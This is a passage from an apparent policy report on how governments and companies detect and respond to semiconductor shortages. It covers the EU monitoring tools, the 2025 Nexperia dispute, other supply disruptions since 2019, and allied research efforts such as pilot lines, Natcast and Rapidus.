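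Prices on the open market, where brokers sell chips that nobody has reserved, react quickly to actual or rumoured scarcity. Average import prices move more slowly because many buyers have contracts.

Professional forecasts are not much help in predicting chip shortages. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung compared market analysts' one-year forecasts with what happened between 2014 and 2021 and found an average error of around 6%, with errors above 10% common. For 2015, all the analysts predicted growth, but the market shrank. These forecasts also cover the whole chip market, so they can miss a shortage of one type of chip while total sales are falling.

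Mapping where companies make chips and get their inputs, as the OECD does, helps identify risks that change more slowly. It shows which plants and materials would be hardest to replace, so it can help officials decide which warnings to check first. The industry also does its own mapping. A working group at SEMI, the chip industry's global trade association, is developing a common method for tracing suppliers' own suppliers and rating risks such as dependence on a single source.

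### What companies tell governments

In September 2021, the US Department of Commerce asked companies about the chip shortage. Of the 164 responses it received, only 44 came from chip companies and 55 from companies in industries that use chips, according to the think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. The think tank takes the low number from chip companies as evidence that firms share little information when they see no benefit.

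The number of respondents alone does not prove that, because a few companies make most of the world's chips and 44 respondents could in principle cover a large part of production. Better evidence is that some companies hesitated to answer until the administration warned that it might compel them. The responses helped explain a shortage that was already about a year old, and a single request could not show whether stocks were still falling a few months later.

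The US government also set up an early alert system in September 2021 for Covid outbreaks that threatened to close chip plants abroad. Such outbreaks become known before shipments stop, so the system could give useful warning of one cause of shortages. It was not designed to detect a surge in orders.

The EU's online alert system, which began as a pilot, relies on organisations affected by a shortage to fill in a form, as Electropages' *EU's New Monitoring System Aims to Secure Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2023) describes. Most will already be short of chips when they fill it in, so the system is better suited to confirming a shortage than predicting one. They get no chips in return for reporting, and the European Commission's 2026 evaluation found that companies had under-used the system.

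That evaluation rests on a fair number of opinions and rather little from the companies that buy chips. The Commission received 103 replies to its public consultation and 209 to a separate call for evidence, and it held 17 workshops and 17 interviews. Its four targeted surveys drew 64 responses:

| Survey | Responses |
| --- | --- |
| National authorities | 24 |
| Research organisations and chip designers | 17 |
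| Supply chain companies | 16 |
| Industrial users of chips | 7 |

Seven users cannot represent carmakers, hospital suppliers, telecoms companies and everyone else who might run short of chips. The Commission acknowledged that participation was low at first and added workshops to make up for it.

In the public consultation, 32 of 93 respondents (34%) said their organisation had its own monitoring system. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 44%. But they volunteered, and organisations that answer a consultation on chips probably watch their supply more closely than most, so the share among all chip users may be lower.

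This matters for a dispute about who should monitor chip supply. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung argued in 2022 that governments should leave detailed monitoring to chipmakers and their customers, since only companies can find substitutes, adjust stocks or move production. It wanted governments to set standards for transparency and concentrate on long-term mapping. Its argument about who can act is convincing for most disruptions. But three years later about two-thirds of those 93 organisations still had no monitoring system, so governments that left the job to industry would be relying on work that many companies do not do.

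Companies have several reasons to withhold data besides protecting trade secrets. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung pointed out that under the original plan information flowed only from industry to government, and that chipmakers could not tell whether Brussels would share their data with Washington. The Industry Advisory Group's *Industry Policy Blueprint for Semiconductor Sovereignty, Competitiveness and Resilience* (2026), a report from 16 semiconductor and technology companies, criticizes officials for making ad hoc requests and not making clear how they used or interpreted the answers.

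The group also concluded that the EU had so far failed in its aim of anticipating shortages. The Commission's evaluation is more favourable, describing the monitoring work as largely effective in moving towards a deep understanding of supply chains. Both can be right, because officials may understand a supply chain quite well and still be unable to predict when it will fail. The companies want a formal role in the European Semiconductor Board's work, which gives them a motive to stress its failings, but the Commission's own admission about the alert system supports their conclusion.

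Encryption might ease the problem of secrecy. SC4EU, a European research project, plans an anonymous survey of chip demand, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. The survey would use multi-party computation, which lets companies work out a total without revealing their own figures. In a simple version, three companies need 40, 25 and 10 chips. Each splits its number into three random parts that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. Each company then adds up the parts it holds and announces the result. The three results sum to 75, the total demand, but no company has seen another's number.

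The technique keeps answers private but doesn't ensure they are truthful. Still, companies would have less reason to exaggerate than when placing orders, because the survey wouldn't be used to allocate chips. Its lack of detail is a bigger limitation. The survey would ask about broad categories, and the project would then use AI to estimate demand for narrower ones. Those estimates could easily miss a shortage of a single part.

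### Where the methods disagree

The next table compares what the methods can detect. The timings are rough judgements.

| Method | Best at detecting | How early | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News and disaster monitoring | Accidents and export bans | Within hours or days of the event | Does not show which buyers will run short |
| Lead times | Full fabs and rising orders | Weeks or months before deliveries fall | Panic orders also lengthen them |
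| Buyers' stocks | How soon factories will stop | Days or weeks before they do | Companies must agree to share them |
| Open-market prices | Sudden scarcity | Within days or weeks | Rumours move them too |
| Customs data | A lasting fall in imports | Often months after the cause | Codes are broad and public data are late |
| Company alerts | A specific missing part | Usually once the company is short | Few companies report |
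| Mapping | Places where a loss would do most harm | Years ahead, but without a date | Does not track current supply |

In early 2021, news reports would have revealed the power cut in Taiwan at once, while EU import data would have shown little for months. In the winter of 2022 to 2023, by contrast, SCAN signalled distress in a small part of the memory market while most memory was plentiful. Hoarding is a likely explanation for long lead times when buyers' stocks are also high, but long lead times are much more worrying when stocks are falling. Stock data is therefore the most useful check on the other methods, but it is also among the data that companies are most reluctant to share.

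### The exercise of November 2025

Officials also need to know how they would respond to a warning. On 24 November 2025 the Commission brought representatives of all 27 member states to Brussels for a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an imaginary crisis. They came from the European Semiconductor Board and from the Council working party on industry, whose members would advise on activating the EU's emergency powers. ChipDiplo, a consortium partly funded by the EU, wrote the scenario, in which a plausible event hit the world's chipmaking centres and cut supplies to Europe.

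The JRC briefed each country on its own position, using the EU's supply chain mapping. The players worked out how a shortage would affect European industry and critical sectors such as energy, health and transport. They then discussed how to limit the damage, including by using the Chips Act's emergency tools. The exercise covered the period of alerts and preventive steps before a formal crisis.

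The European Commission reported that board members responded proactively and cooperatively, and drew general lessons about preparing better and depending less on foreign suppliers. Its most specific lesson was that officials need a mandate to collect precise and reliable data before a crisis begins. The Commission proposed such a mandate about six months later, so the finding suited its plans. But the dispute over Nexperia had exposed the same lack of data weeks before the exercise, which makes the lesson more credible.

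The exercise tested coordination rather than detection, since the organisers had written the disruption into the scenario. Because the players represented governments, it also could not show whether a chipmaker would hand over its stock figures in time. A harder exercise would start with conflicting evidence, such as lengthening lead times, a SCAN alarm for diodes and no sign of an accident. It would include carmakers and distributors with reasons to withhold information, and the players would have to decide whether there was a shortage.

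## What happened in real disruptions

Six weeks before the Brussels exercise, carmakers learned that Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips, could no longer guarantee deliveries. The dispute behind that notice is the best-documented recent case of governments and companies reacting to a chip shortage, because the Dutch government, an Amsterdam court and the European Commission have all published accounts of it. Four other disruptions since 2019 provide context for it. The important facts in each case are when the first signal appeared, who noticed it, whether allied governments used a warning channel, what they did next and how long supply took to recover.

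### Why European wafers went to China

Nexperia makes diodes, transistors and other parts that each perform one electrical function, such as letting current flow in a single direction. Ferenczy, Fang and Tozzi (2026), in *Strategic Autonomy Requires a Strategic Partner*, put its output at more than 110 billion parts a year, about 9.7% of the world market for such parts. An electric car can contain up to 3,000 semiconductor devices, and a missing ten-cent diode can delay production of a €60,000 car.

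The Dutch chipmaker NXP sold Nexperia to Chinese investors in 2017, and Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, took a majority stake in 2019. Nexperia continued to process wafers at fabs in Hamburg and near Manchester, but it sent most of them to its plant in Dongguan, in southern China, to be cut into chips, packaged and tested. It did this because a company that sells parts for a few cents each has to package them wherever that is cheapest.

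The head of Nexperia's Chinese unit said that about 70% of the company's shipments left from Dongguan before the dispute (Yicai Global, *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026). Ferenczy and colleagues put the Dongguan plant's share of the company's packaging and testing capacity at nearly 80%. So although Europe had the fabs, which are the hardest part of the chain to replace, it could not get finished chips without China.

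### The Dutch order and the Chinese block

Western governments had worried about Nexperia's ownership for years. Britain forced it to sell a fab in Wales, and Germany excluded it from a subsidy programme. Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, also controlled Wingtech. By June 2025 US officials had reportedly told the Dutch government that Nexperia would stay subject to American export restrictions unless it replaced him and separated itself further from Wingtech, according to Morgan Lewis' *Dutch and German Regulators Scrutinize Nexperia Transactions Amid US Export Pressures* (2025).

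Events then moved quickly.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 18 September | The Dutch economy ministry receives the first reports that money and technology are leaving Nexperia for a foreign company controlled by its chief executive |
| 25 September | Economy minister Vincent Karremans decides in principle to intervene |
| 29 September | The United States extends export restrictions on blacklisted companies to their subsidiaries |
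| 30 September | Karremans issues an order giving him a veto over Nexperia's decisions |
| 2 October | An Amsterdam court suspends the chief executive |
| 4 October | China blocks exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites |
| 7 October | The court places all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator |
| 10 October | Nexperia warns customers that it cannot guarantee deliveries |
| 12 October | The Dutch government makes its order public |
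| Early November | China eases the block for civilian buyers |
| 19 November | Karremans suspends the order |

Karremans gave parliament most of these dates in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). He also described advanced plans to close or sharply shrink Nexperia's European factories and research sites once enough knowledge and money had left. DutchNews.nl reported in *Minister to brief parliament on “historic” takeover at Nexperia* (2025) that his order was based on a 1952 law no minister had used before. The order let him block or reverse decisions that could harm the company or Europe's supply, while normal production continued, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025).

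In a separate court case, several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes, to intervene. The court later stressed that the minister's order had played no part in its decision. Some Dutch MPs were less sure the two were unconnected. One of them, Laurens Dassen, pointed to a letter from the state's lawyer that seemed to him to contradict the minister's statement that he had not been involved in the proceedings.

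China's export block covered every Nexperia site in the country. Wafers from Hamburg could still enter Dongguan, but the packaged chips could not leave. Most customers had no warning before the block, and Nexperia's notice reached them six days after it began.

### What carmakers lost and how they coped

Honda suffered the most visible losses. It stopped production at its plant in Celaya, Mexico, in late October and reduced output in the United States and Canada. In November it expected the chip shortage to lower its annual operating profit by about ¥150 billion, roughly $1 billion. In Germany, the parts maker Bosch cut some workers' hours, while Volkswagen kept its main factories running. The damage was far smaller than in 2021, when a shortage of many kinds of chips lasted more than a year.

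Car companies had found solutions by March 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *Europe's chip crisis* (2026). Replacing a supplier would usually have taken longer. Ferenczy and colleagues estimate that it commonly takes 12 to 24 months to replace an approved supplier of car chips, because the new part has to pass safety and reliability tests. At that rate, a company that began in October 2025 would finish between October 2026 and October 2027.

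The two accounts are consistent if most of the solutions needed no new approval. A buyer with a second supplier already approved could order more from it. Others could use up stocks or pay brokers' higher prices. Ferenczy and colleagues say that Taiwanese manufacturers with European approval helped carmakers in this way during the pandemic, but that carmakers dropped them once cheaper Chinese supply returned. The three authors argue for closer ties with Taiwan, and two of them work for a research institute in Taipei. They also rely partly on an anonymous executive at a Taiwanese chipmaker. Their account of buyers' behaviour is still plausible, because a second supplier costs money every year and helps only in a crisis.

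### How the block eased

Diplomacy led China to ease its export ban on Nexperia's chips. Karremans spoke to China's commerce minister on 21 October without an immediate result. On 30 October Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, and two days later the White House announced that China would allow exports to resume. The United States also agreed to suspend its new rule on subsidiaries for a year. China then eased the ban for makers of civilian equipment, and supplies partly resumed, as DutchNews.nl (2025) reported.

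Karremans suspended his order only on 19 November, after Dutch officials held talks in Beijing. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), he called the steps China had already taken "a show of goodwill". The suspension therefore cannot have caused the first easing, although China may have expected it. The sequence suggests that the deal between Washington and Beijing mattered more than anything Europe did, but the Dutch and the Commission were talking to China throughout, and outsiders cannot tell how much each set of talks contributed.

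By then Nexperia had split. In late October its Dutch headquarters had stopped sending wafers to its plant in Dongguan, saying the plant had not paid for them. So when China allowed exports again, the plant had chips in stock but no new European wafers to package. The European Commission found that shipments of available chips were continuing in December, though with uncertainties. Honda paused production at plants in Japan and China for several days around the new year.

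On 11 February 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered a full investigation of Nexperia. Its *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* lists the reasons: a conflict of interest that the company had handled carelessly, signs that as sanctions approached the chief executive had changed strategy without consulting colleagues, and broken agreements with the ministry. The court kept the chief executive suspended and left the shares with the administrator. It also found that the rift between the Chinese divisions and the rest of the company had severely disrupted production and seriously endangered deliveries.

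### Two companies in all but name

The split had hardened by late 2026. In August the Chinese unit's top executive said it had reached mass production on 12-inch wafers less than 11 months after losing its European wafers, according to *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026) in the state-owned *China Daily*. Yicai Global describes a similar recovery, also based on the management's account. Neither report shows that carmakers outside China have approved the new parts. Still, if the management is right, China needed less than a year to make the missing wafers itself, which answers a question Dassen asked in December 2025.

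The two sides are now fighting in the courts of both countries. Wingtech sued in Dongguan in May, demanding 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and control of Nexperia, and the court froze some of the company's assets. Nexperia wants $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants, which it accuses of setting up a rival supply chain (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). In June an adviser to the Dutch Supreme Court recommended that it let the Amsterdam court's earlier rulings stand (Dutch IT Channel, *Advocaat-generaal*).

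On 11 November the Amsterdam court told Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia and withdraw claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reported that Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no effect in China. The court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia are looking for investors. They deny wanting to divide the company, but Wingtech says they have proposed separating Nexperia's Chinese operations, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

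Chip supply began to recover after about a month, but the supply chain that had produced the chips still has not recovered after 13 months. A permanent division would not necessarily be bad for buyers, who could end up with two suppliers instead of one. But the European half would first need to build or hire packaging capacity elsewhere to replace what Dongguan used to ship.

### Why officials struggled to measure the exposure

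In October 2025 EU officials needed to know which factories used Nexperia's parts, how many weeks of stock they had, and whether hospitals or power companies were at risk. Companies in the EU, the United States and Japan had warned of delayed shipments and licences, but nobody could add up the effects across Europe. The European Commission cites the case as an example of its "partial system-level visibility".

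Customs figures show how many diodes arrive from China, but not which company made them or who buys them. They may also have made Europe look safer than it was. The Commission's SCAN method compares imports with EU production. If the production figures include wafers from Hamburg, those wafers count as European supply, even though nobody can use them until a plant in Asia has packaged them.

The parts were also too cheap to stand out in import values. Nexperia usually sold to distributors or parts makers, so many carmakers had to ask their suppliers which components used Nexperia's products.

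The EU's emergency powers would have been of little use even if officials had known the answers. The Commission can order some European plants to serve critical customers first, but the missing production step was in China. Chips bought on behalf of several governments would have been stopped at the same closed border. Officials badly wanted data because they could have used it to help hospitals and utilities find the remaining stocks. The Commission shared what it learned with member states through the European Semiconductor Board.

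### Could monitoring have predicted it?

Some defenders of the EU's monitoring system could argue that this was not a failure of market monitoring. The trigger was an allied government's secret decision, not a fab fire or a surge in orders, and no indicator of prices, stocks or lead times would have picked it up.

This argument is right about timing. There was probably nothing unusual in Nexperia's deliveries before 30 September. The people who knew in advance were in government. Dutch officials had the first reports 16 days before China's block, and Karremans made his decision in principle nine days before it.

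The trigger is less clear than the argument implies. China acted five days after the US rule, four days after the Dutch order and two days after the court's first suspension. Beijing blamed the Dutch government, but it is unclear from the dates alone whether any one of these steps would have been enough to make China act. All three came from allied countries, which strengthens the general point that governments promising to warn one another about shortages can also cause them.

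Market monitoring could have revealed the weak point, though not when the disruption would happen. Bonnet and Ciani, the economists who applied SCAN to chips, had already rated diodes and nine other products at medium or high risk, using 2021 data. Nexperia's ownership was public, and Britain and Germany had already acted on it. A map of the company's plants would have shown how much of its output passed through Dongguan. From these facts, an official in 2024 could have concluded that a quarrel with China over Nexperia could stop European car factories. With a year's notice of that risk, carmakers could have approved a second supplier for at least some parts.

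### Whether the Dutch should have warned their allies

Dutch minister Karremans made a "conscious choice" not to tell European allies, Washington or Beijing before he ordered the Nexperia takeover, according to Telecomlive's *Dutch minister defends Nexperia takeover amid chip supply strains* (2025). He informed Britain and Germany on the day of the order. The United States and China heard almost immediately after he issued it, and China was told because of a Dutch policy of "no surprises". He does not list the European Commission among those he told that day.

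MPs argued about this choice in a December debate, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Beleid en keuzes van de minister van EZ omtrent Nexperia*. Claire Martens-America, from the minister's own party, said that he had only days or even hours to act, and that news shared around Europe might have reached China too soon. She compared consulting other European countries first to asking the neighbours for permission while the house was on fire. Dassen accepted that the minister had to intervene, but thought he could have telephoned his European colleagues. He thought their support would have strengthened the Netherlands' position against China, and that the government had missed several earlier signals.

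Martens-America has the better case for secrecy before 30 September. If the chief executive was moving technology out of the company, a leak could have helped him finish. Her argument is much weaker for the days after 4 October, when China had already told the Dutch government about its block and there was nothing left to hide from Beijing. Karremans says intensive contact with other EU countries, international partners and the Commission began with the court's decision of 7 October. Customers heard on 10 October and, according to Dassen, parliament heard on 14 October. An alert on 4 October would have given factories almost a week more to look for stock, with little diplomatic harm.

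An early warning could have let customers increase the supply of chips outside China by moving finished chips out of Dongguan before the block began on 4 October. In most shortages, by contrast, a buyer who stocks up early takes chips from someone else. If the plant held two weeks' worth of finished chips for foreign buyers, moving them all out would have covered about half of a four-week block. But a sudden rush to empty the warehouse would have alerted Beijing, which could have closed the border sooner.

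In December, the Dutch government asked other EU ministers to learn from the disruption. In the Council of the European Union's *Nexperia update and next steps* (2025), it called for measures to make supply more secure, but did not propose that governments warn one another before taking a step like its own. However, DutchNews.nl reported that Karremans was reassured that China, which is not an ally, would tell him about any plans to move production or expertise out of the Netherlands.

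### Gallium and germanium

The only publicly described use of the US-EU early warning mechanism concerned China's 2023 restrictions on gallium and germanium exports. Chipmakers use gallium in radio and power chips, and germanium in some high-speed chips and optical equipment. China produced about 98% of the world's newly refined gallium and around 60% of its germanium. On 3 July it announced that exporters of either metal would need a licence from 1 August.

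That announcement was the first clear signal, and everyone received it at the same time. It gave buyers four weeks' notice, more than most allied warnings could provide, and many used the time to stock up. China's germanium exports jumped in July, and Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal in August. Shipments resumed in the autumn as Beijing granted licences to individual companies, but buyers faced delays and higher prices.

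Washington and Brussels activated their mechanism after the announcement. They said in a later joint statement that it helped them monitor the gallium and germanium markets, but they have not announced any resulting purchase, release of stocks or change in Chinese licensing. Relief came from licences and existing stocks. The mechanism did not change the US government's reserves, which included germanium but no gallium.

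Officials may have used monitoring to find out whether China was treating American and European buyers differently, by comparing which companies were getting licences, and to reassure manufacturers that supplies had not stopped for good. There is no public evidence that they did either. Seventeen months of monitoring had given American buyers no public warning when China banned exports of both metals to the United States in December 2024. The ban took effect immediately, and China suspended it only in November 2025.

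### Japan's controls on South Korea

Allies gave each other even less notice in 2019. On 1 July Japan announced that from 4 July its companies would need a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and displays. South Korea bought more than 90% of two of them from Japan and about 44% of the third. Japan cited weaknesses in South Korea's export controls. South Korea's government saw the move as retaliation for court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War.

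Japan and South Korea had no chip-warning channel, but Samsung and SK Hynix kept their fabs running. The companies had stocks of the three chemicals and found other suppliers in South Korea and Europe, and Japan approved the first shipments in August. Japan lifted the special controls on the chemicals in March 2023.

The quarrel also damaged the sharing of military intelligence. In August 2019 South Korea announced that it would leave the two countries' intelligence-sharing pact, and it reversed course only hours before the pact was due to expire in November. When an information channel depends on goodwill, either government can use it as leverage in a dispute, just when both need it.

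### An earthquake and a flood

Governments had less to do after natural disasters. On 3 April 2024, Taiwan had its strongest earthquake in 25 years. TSMC evacuated some of its fabs and reported that more than 70% of its equipment was working again within ten hours. It later estimated its losses at about NT$3 billion, or less than $100 million, and did not change its revenue forecast for the year.

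TSMC was the first to know the state of its fabs, and it reported their condition publicly. Its statements probably did as much to prevent hoarding as a confidential alert between governments could have. But the quick recovery in supply depended on the company having prepared its buildings and machines for earthquakes.

The second case began in late September 2024, when Hurricane Helene flooded Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina whose mines supply most of the world's high-purity quartz. Manufacturers make the quartz into crucibles for melting silicon, which they then form into the crystals that become wafers. The two mining companies stopped work on 26 September, and news reports soon warned of a global chip shortage.

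No shortage followed. Production restarted within about two weeks, and companies further along the supply chain had enough quartz and crucibles to keep going. This was a well-known chokepoint, so anyone with a map of the supply chain would have been right to worry. But the map didn't show the size of the stocks, which determined whether a two-week stoppage mattered. Officials with those figures could have calmed buyers on the first day.

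### Response times compared

The table counts notice from the first public signal to the disruption, except for Nexperia, where the Dutch government knew first.

| Case | Notice before the disruption | Who knew first | Allied channel | What helped most | First recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan and South Korea, 2019 | 3 days | Japanese government | None | Stocks, licences, other suppliers | About 5 weeks |
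| Gallium and germanium, 2023 | 4 weeks | Chinese government | US-EU mechanism, for monitoring | Stocks, licences | 2 to 3 months |
| Taiwan earthquake, April 2024 | None | TSMC | None known | Earthquake-proofing | Hours to days |
| Spruce Pine, September 2024 | A few days, from storm forecasts | Mining companies | None known | Stocks, repairs | About 2 weeks |
| Nexperia, 2025 | 16 days for Dutch officials, none for most buyers | Dutch government | Direct contacts, then the European Semiconductor Board | Diplomacy, other suppliers | About 1 month |

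First recovery means some goods were moving again, but the full effects could last much longer. Japan's controls on the chemicals stayed in place for almost four years, and Nexperia is still divided.

No government has publicly described using an allied channel during a disruption of chip inputs in 2026. The year's main chip shortage was in memory and came from demand for AI, so an alert about a lost mine or factory would not have addressed it.

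### How much the warnings contributed

There is no public evidence that a warning from one allied government to another kept a factory open in any of the five cases. Stocks provided extra time in at least three of them, and diplomacy or licensing decisions allowed trade to resume in all three export disputes. The most useful notice came from China in July 2023, when it published its new rules four weeks before they took effect.

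Warnings can work, but usually indirectly, by helping people take other measures. A buyer who hears of an export rule and fills a warehouse benefits from both the notice and the stock, but the stock tends to get the credit in case histories because it is easier to count. A minister may reach a deal sooner because officials abroad supplied good figures on the damage, while the public hears only about the deal. Isolating the effect of the information requires knowing what the buyer or minister would have done a week later without it, and published accounts rarely include enough detail to tell.

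Successful warnings are also the least likely to become public. If an official in Tokyo tells a colleague in Brussels about a failing supplier, and a few companies quietly move their orders, no shortage occurs and there is nothing to report. Both governments may also want to keep the warning secret, to protect the supplier or avoid panic buying. The known cases therefore probably make allied channels look less useful than they are. It is impossible to tell how much less, because a channel that prevents shortages this way and one that nobody uses both leave no public record.

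Comparing similar companies within the October 2025 crisis would be the closest substitute for observing what an earlier Dutch telephone call would have changed. Some parts makers must have heard about China's block on 4 or 5 October from their own contacts in Dongguan, while others waited for Nexperia's letter on the 10th. The difference in production days lost between the two groups, after allowing for differences in stocks and approved suppliers, would be a rough measure of how much six days' warning helps. The companies have the delivery records and production logs needed for this comparison but have not published them.

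## Joint research and workforce training

In the disruptions since 2019, stocks and alternative suppliers did more to keep factories running than warnings did. But creating an alternative supplier takes years, because someone has to find a substitute material or develop a process, make it work at industrial scale and hire people who can run it. Governments hope that sharing this work with allies will make it cheaper and faster. They mostly report inputs, such as money spent and students enrolled. The outcomes that matter for a future shortage are new processes in use, trainees working in fabs and finished chips.

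### Substitutes for scarce chemicals

PFAS are a large family of long-lasting fluorine compounds. Chipmakers use them in lithography coatings, etching, seals and coolants. Some are toxic, so regulators are restricting them. In 2022 a pollution dispute with the Flemish authorities halted production at a 3M plant in Belgium that made much of the world's coolant for etching machines, and chipmakers rushed to find other suppliers. A good substitute would protect chipmakers against a ban or the loss of such a plant.

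In Leuven in April 2024, the United States and the EU said they would keep looking for ways to research substitutes together. Their only specific idea, according to USTR's *U.S-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024), was to use AI and digital twins (detailed computer models of a material or process) to speed up the search. They named no projects or budget.

In 2024 the Chips Joint Undertaking, which funds chip research for the EU, and South Korea's National Research Foundation chose four three-year joint projects. Each side is contributing about €6 million in total. The teams are working on ways to combine different kinds of chip in one package and on chips loosely modelled on the brain. Under EU research rules, European partners own what they invent. The funding, about €3 million per project, pays for laboratory work, but a fab would need far more money and several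 more years to use the results. The EU's 2023 memorandum with Japan also covers research but sets no budget.

### Europe's shared pilot lines

A pilot line is a small production line with industrial machines, where companies and researchers test a process before anyone builds a fab for it. A single extreme ultraviolet lithography machine costs well over €150 million, so few companies could afford such a line alone. The EU and its member states are spending a total of €3.7 billion on five.

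| Pilot line | Coordinator | What it develops | Public money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NanoIC | imec, Belgium | The newest logic processes | €1,400 million |
| FAMES | CEA-Leti, France | Low-power chips on insulated silicon | €829 million |
| APECS | Fraunhofer, Germany | Ways to join several chips in one package | €733 million |
| PIXEurope | ICFO, Spain | Chips that use light | €380 million |
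| WBG | CNR, Italy | Power chips made from materials other than silicon | €351 million |

Any company in the supply chain can apply to use the lines on equal terms. In late 2025 the lines were only starting up, and late tool deliveries had delayed some of them. The European Commission expected all five to reach full capacity by the end of 2026. Even then they will make test wafers rather than chips for sale. They can help prevent a shortage only if a company moves a process from a line into a fab. The Chips Joint Undertaking opened a separate €50 million call in November 2025 to encourage such transfers in packaging.

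The EU also funds competence centres, which give small companies technical advice and help develop skills. Every member state and Norway had one by the end of 2025. Each can get up to €1 million a year from the EU for four years, matched by the national government. That would pay for perhaps 20 specialists and little equipment. The European Commission calls the centres operational, but it describes their training work only as a mandate and a focus group that is to create courses, and it doesn't say how many people have been trained. A separate partnership promotes a much larger target of retraining half of Europe's chip workforce every year by 2030.

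### The US National Semiconductor Technology Center

The American counterpart to these lines has mostly disappeared. In the CHIPS Act of 2022, Congress gave the Commerce Department $11 billion for research, including a National Semiconductor Technology Center where companies, universities and government would work together. The Biden administration chose Natcast, a new non-profit, to run it. *Department of Commerce Finalizes Long-Term Partnership with Natcast* put the award at up to $6.3 billion, while the Trump administration later put it at up to $7.4 billion.

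Natcast signed up about 200 members, among them Nvidia, Intel and South Korea's Samsung. In 2024 the US and Japanese governments also welcomed plans for the center to work with its Japanese equivalent. In August 2025, the Commerce Department cancelled its agreement with Natcast. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Natcast CEO Letter* (2025) argues that officials had set up Natcast in violation of federal law, so the agreement had never been valid. The department also called Natcast a "slush fund", according to Reuters' *US Commerce voids Biden's $7.4 billion semiconductor research grant deal* (2025), and gave the center to its own National Institute of Standards and Technology. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Facility Threatened as Commerce Department Pulls $7.4B in CHIPS Funding* reported that the decision put in doubt a research facility in Tempe, Arizona, due to open in 2028.

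The center still exists in law, but a year later it was not functioning as Congress intended. The US Government Accountability Office (2026), in *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements*, found that the Commerce Department had cancelled $7.8 billion of the $11 billion in research awards and lacked a sufficiently detailed plan to re-establish the center. The department had also cancelled or paused awards in its advanced packaging programme. It accepted the office's recommendation to draw up plans and timelines.

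Foreign members and partners had no say in any of this. A year before the cancellation, Darío Gil, then IBM's research director, told a forum that rebuilding chip production would require "very sustained commitments" between the United States and its allies. He expected the United States to have 20% to 30% of the world's advanced logic capacity by the early 2030s at best, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Reimagining Supply Chains for National Resiliency* (2025). IBM benefits financially from lasting international research partnerships, but Natcast's experience supports Gil's point, because the programme needed a decade of steady funding and its main agreement lasted seven months.

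### IBM, imec and Rapidus

The most ambitious attempt to turn allied research into a new supplier is Rapidus, a Japanese chipmaker founded in 2022. Its backers include Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, and the Japanese government has provided $15 billion, according to 凤凰网科技's *日本“全村希望” Rapidus宣布推迟尖端芯片生产* (2026). Rapidus wants to make 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido. When it started, Japan's most advanced logic fabs made chips at around 40 nanometres.

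IBM sold Rapidus the know-how for its 2-nanometre process but does not manufacture the chips (HardverFokusz.hu, *2027-ben indul a japán 2 nanométeres chipgyártás*, 2026). Rapidus sent about 150 engineers to work with IBM researchers in Albany, New York. It also joined a research programme at imec, the Belgian institute that hosts the NanoIC line, to learn about extreme ultraviolet lithography.

Ownership of the know-how was soon disputed. GlobalFoundries, the American chipmaker that bought IBM's chip manufacturing business in 2015, sued IBM in 2023, alleging that IBM had passed GlobalFoundries' trade secrets to Rapidus and others. The two companies settled in January 2025. A country that buys a process from an ally may therefore be drawn into a dispute over who had the right to sell it.

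The transfer helped Rapidus start a pilot line in April 2025 and make working 2-nanometre transistors that summer. But in November 2026, Shilov reported in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* that the company was having trouble with SRAM, the fast memory built into processors.

A block of memory can have faults even when almost all its transistors work. An SRAM cell typically needs six transistors to store one bit, so a block of 100 million bits (12.5 megabytes) has 600 million transistors. If one transistor in a billion fails at random, the block will have an average of 0.6 failures, and the chance that it has none is e^(−0.6), or about 55%. If one in 100 million fails, the average rises to 6 and the chance of no failures falls to about 0.2%. Designers add spare cells to repair some faults, but a factory still needs extremely low failure rates to sell chips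 at a reasonable price.

On 11 November Rapidus said it still aimed to begin mass production between October 2027 and March 2028 (EconoTimes, *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production*, 2026). Three weeks later it kept that target for standard chips, which are for products such as cars and robots, but moved its high-performance chips for AI data centres to April 2028 or later. Each type needs its own design kit, the technical files from which chip designers learn what a process can do, and the high-performance kit is late (Faisal, *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*, 2026).

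Rapidus blames the delay on customers' growing demands. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei, as relayed by Global Times, reported that the company also had trouble with stable production and that its memory cells were well behind schedule. Both explanations can be true, but the technical problems probably matter more, including for the standard chips, which use the same 2-nanometre process. Demand is also uncertain. In July, Rapidus had about 60 potential customers, but none had firmly committed to buying in volume, according to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026). After four years, the partnership has trained engineers and transferred a process, but it has not yet produced chips for sale.

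### Training across borders

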